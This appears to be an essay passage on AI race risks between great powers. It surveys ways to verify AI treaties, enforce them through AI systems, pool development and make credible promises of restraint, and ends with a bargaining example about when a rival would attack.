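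*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AGI could help countries monitor arms-control agreements and might let them make binding commitments. It also explains that AI itself is hard to monitor, because inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, and current tests measure it imprecisely.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade inspectors. It therefore proposes a target of making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long as normal, so that a three-month run would take over 25 years. No one has shown that inspectors could meet this target.

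Inspectors would probably need several methods at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, describes six layers of verification. It finds that earlier research did not make clear how to combine methods so that each covers another's weak points without creating new ones. Researchers have also studied few of the practical questions in detail, so it is hard to judge what is feasible.

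Detecting a violation helps little if the violator is already too strong to punish. Forethought's 2026 essay proposes automatic punishment by AI, which could include damage to the violator's own country. A and B would inspect each other's systems, which would add to the deal's running costs. If B's system had a one in 20 chance of imposing the 0.28 penalty by mistake, the average loss would be 0.014 of the prize.

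The two powers could also become harder to separate. The essay mentions gradually merging overlapping functions, as European states merged their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. It also cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that major powers develop the most advanced AI jointly. A power that depended on shared systems would lose more by breaking away, although the partners would first have to trust each other enough to build them.

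The essay takes a "more hopeful than not" view of whether some combination of these methods could work. The main doubts are that one side may be unable to verify what the other's enforcement system really does, and that political leaders may find the idea too strange. The hope is that jointly designed AI enforcers could be tamper-proof and easy to check, which would make them harder to capture than a human world police force.

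Patell and Guest (2026) give reasons to be less hopeful in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse a given kind of request reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse. Rivals would also need to be confident that the United States had no secret data centres. Even if the AI refused to fight, inventions it had helped to make could be dangerous.

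Limits built into the chips might be harder to remove, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. A guarantee would also have to remain in force when one AI system helped build the next. If engineers made a principle permanent in this way, they might be unable to correct a mistake, and others could use the same method to make harmful principles permanent.

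Making a promise expensive doesn't necessarily make it believable. A country that planned to dominate its rivals would pay a large sum now to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. Patell and Guest think it more promising to put assets in escrow, so that a country gets them back only if it keeps its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and advanced AI could make today's fortunes small by comparison. A later government might also want different things from the one that made the promise.

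*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* proposes research on lie detectors that could show whether leaders mean to follow the treaties they sign, and on AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Even if the lie detectors worked perfectly, leaders could change their minds after the test.

Patell and Guest think a rival may not need complete reassurance, because it might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would get one and use it to destroy other countries. Suppose B has a 0.2 chance of winning a war now and no chance once A has built superintelligence, and that a war would destroy 0.15 of the prize at either time. B expects to get 0.17 of the prize by fighting now, while the most A could credibly promise to leave it later is 0.15, so B attacks. If B instead thinks A has only an even chance of gaining such an advantage, the most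 B can expect from waiting rises to about 0.24. B then has reason to wait, provided A shares enough of what peace saves.
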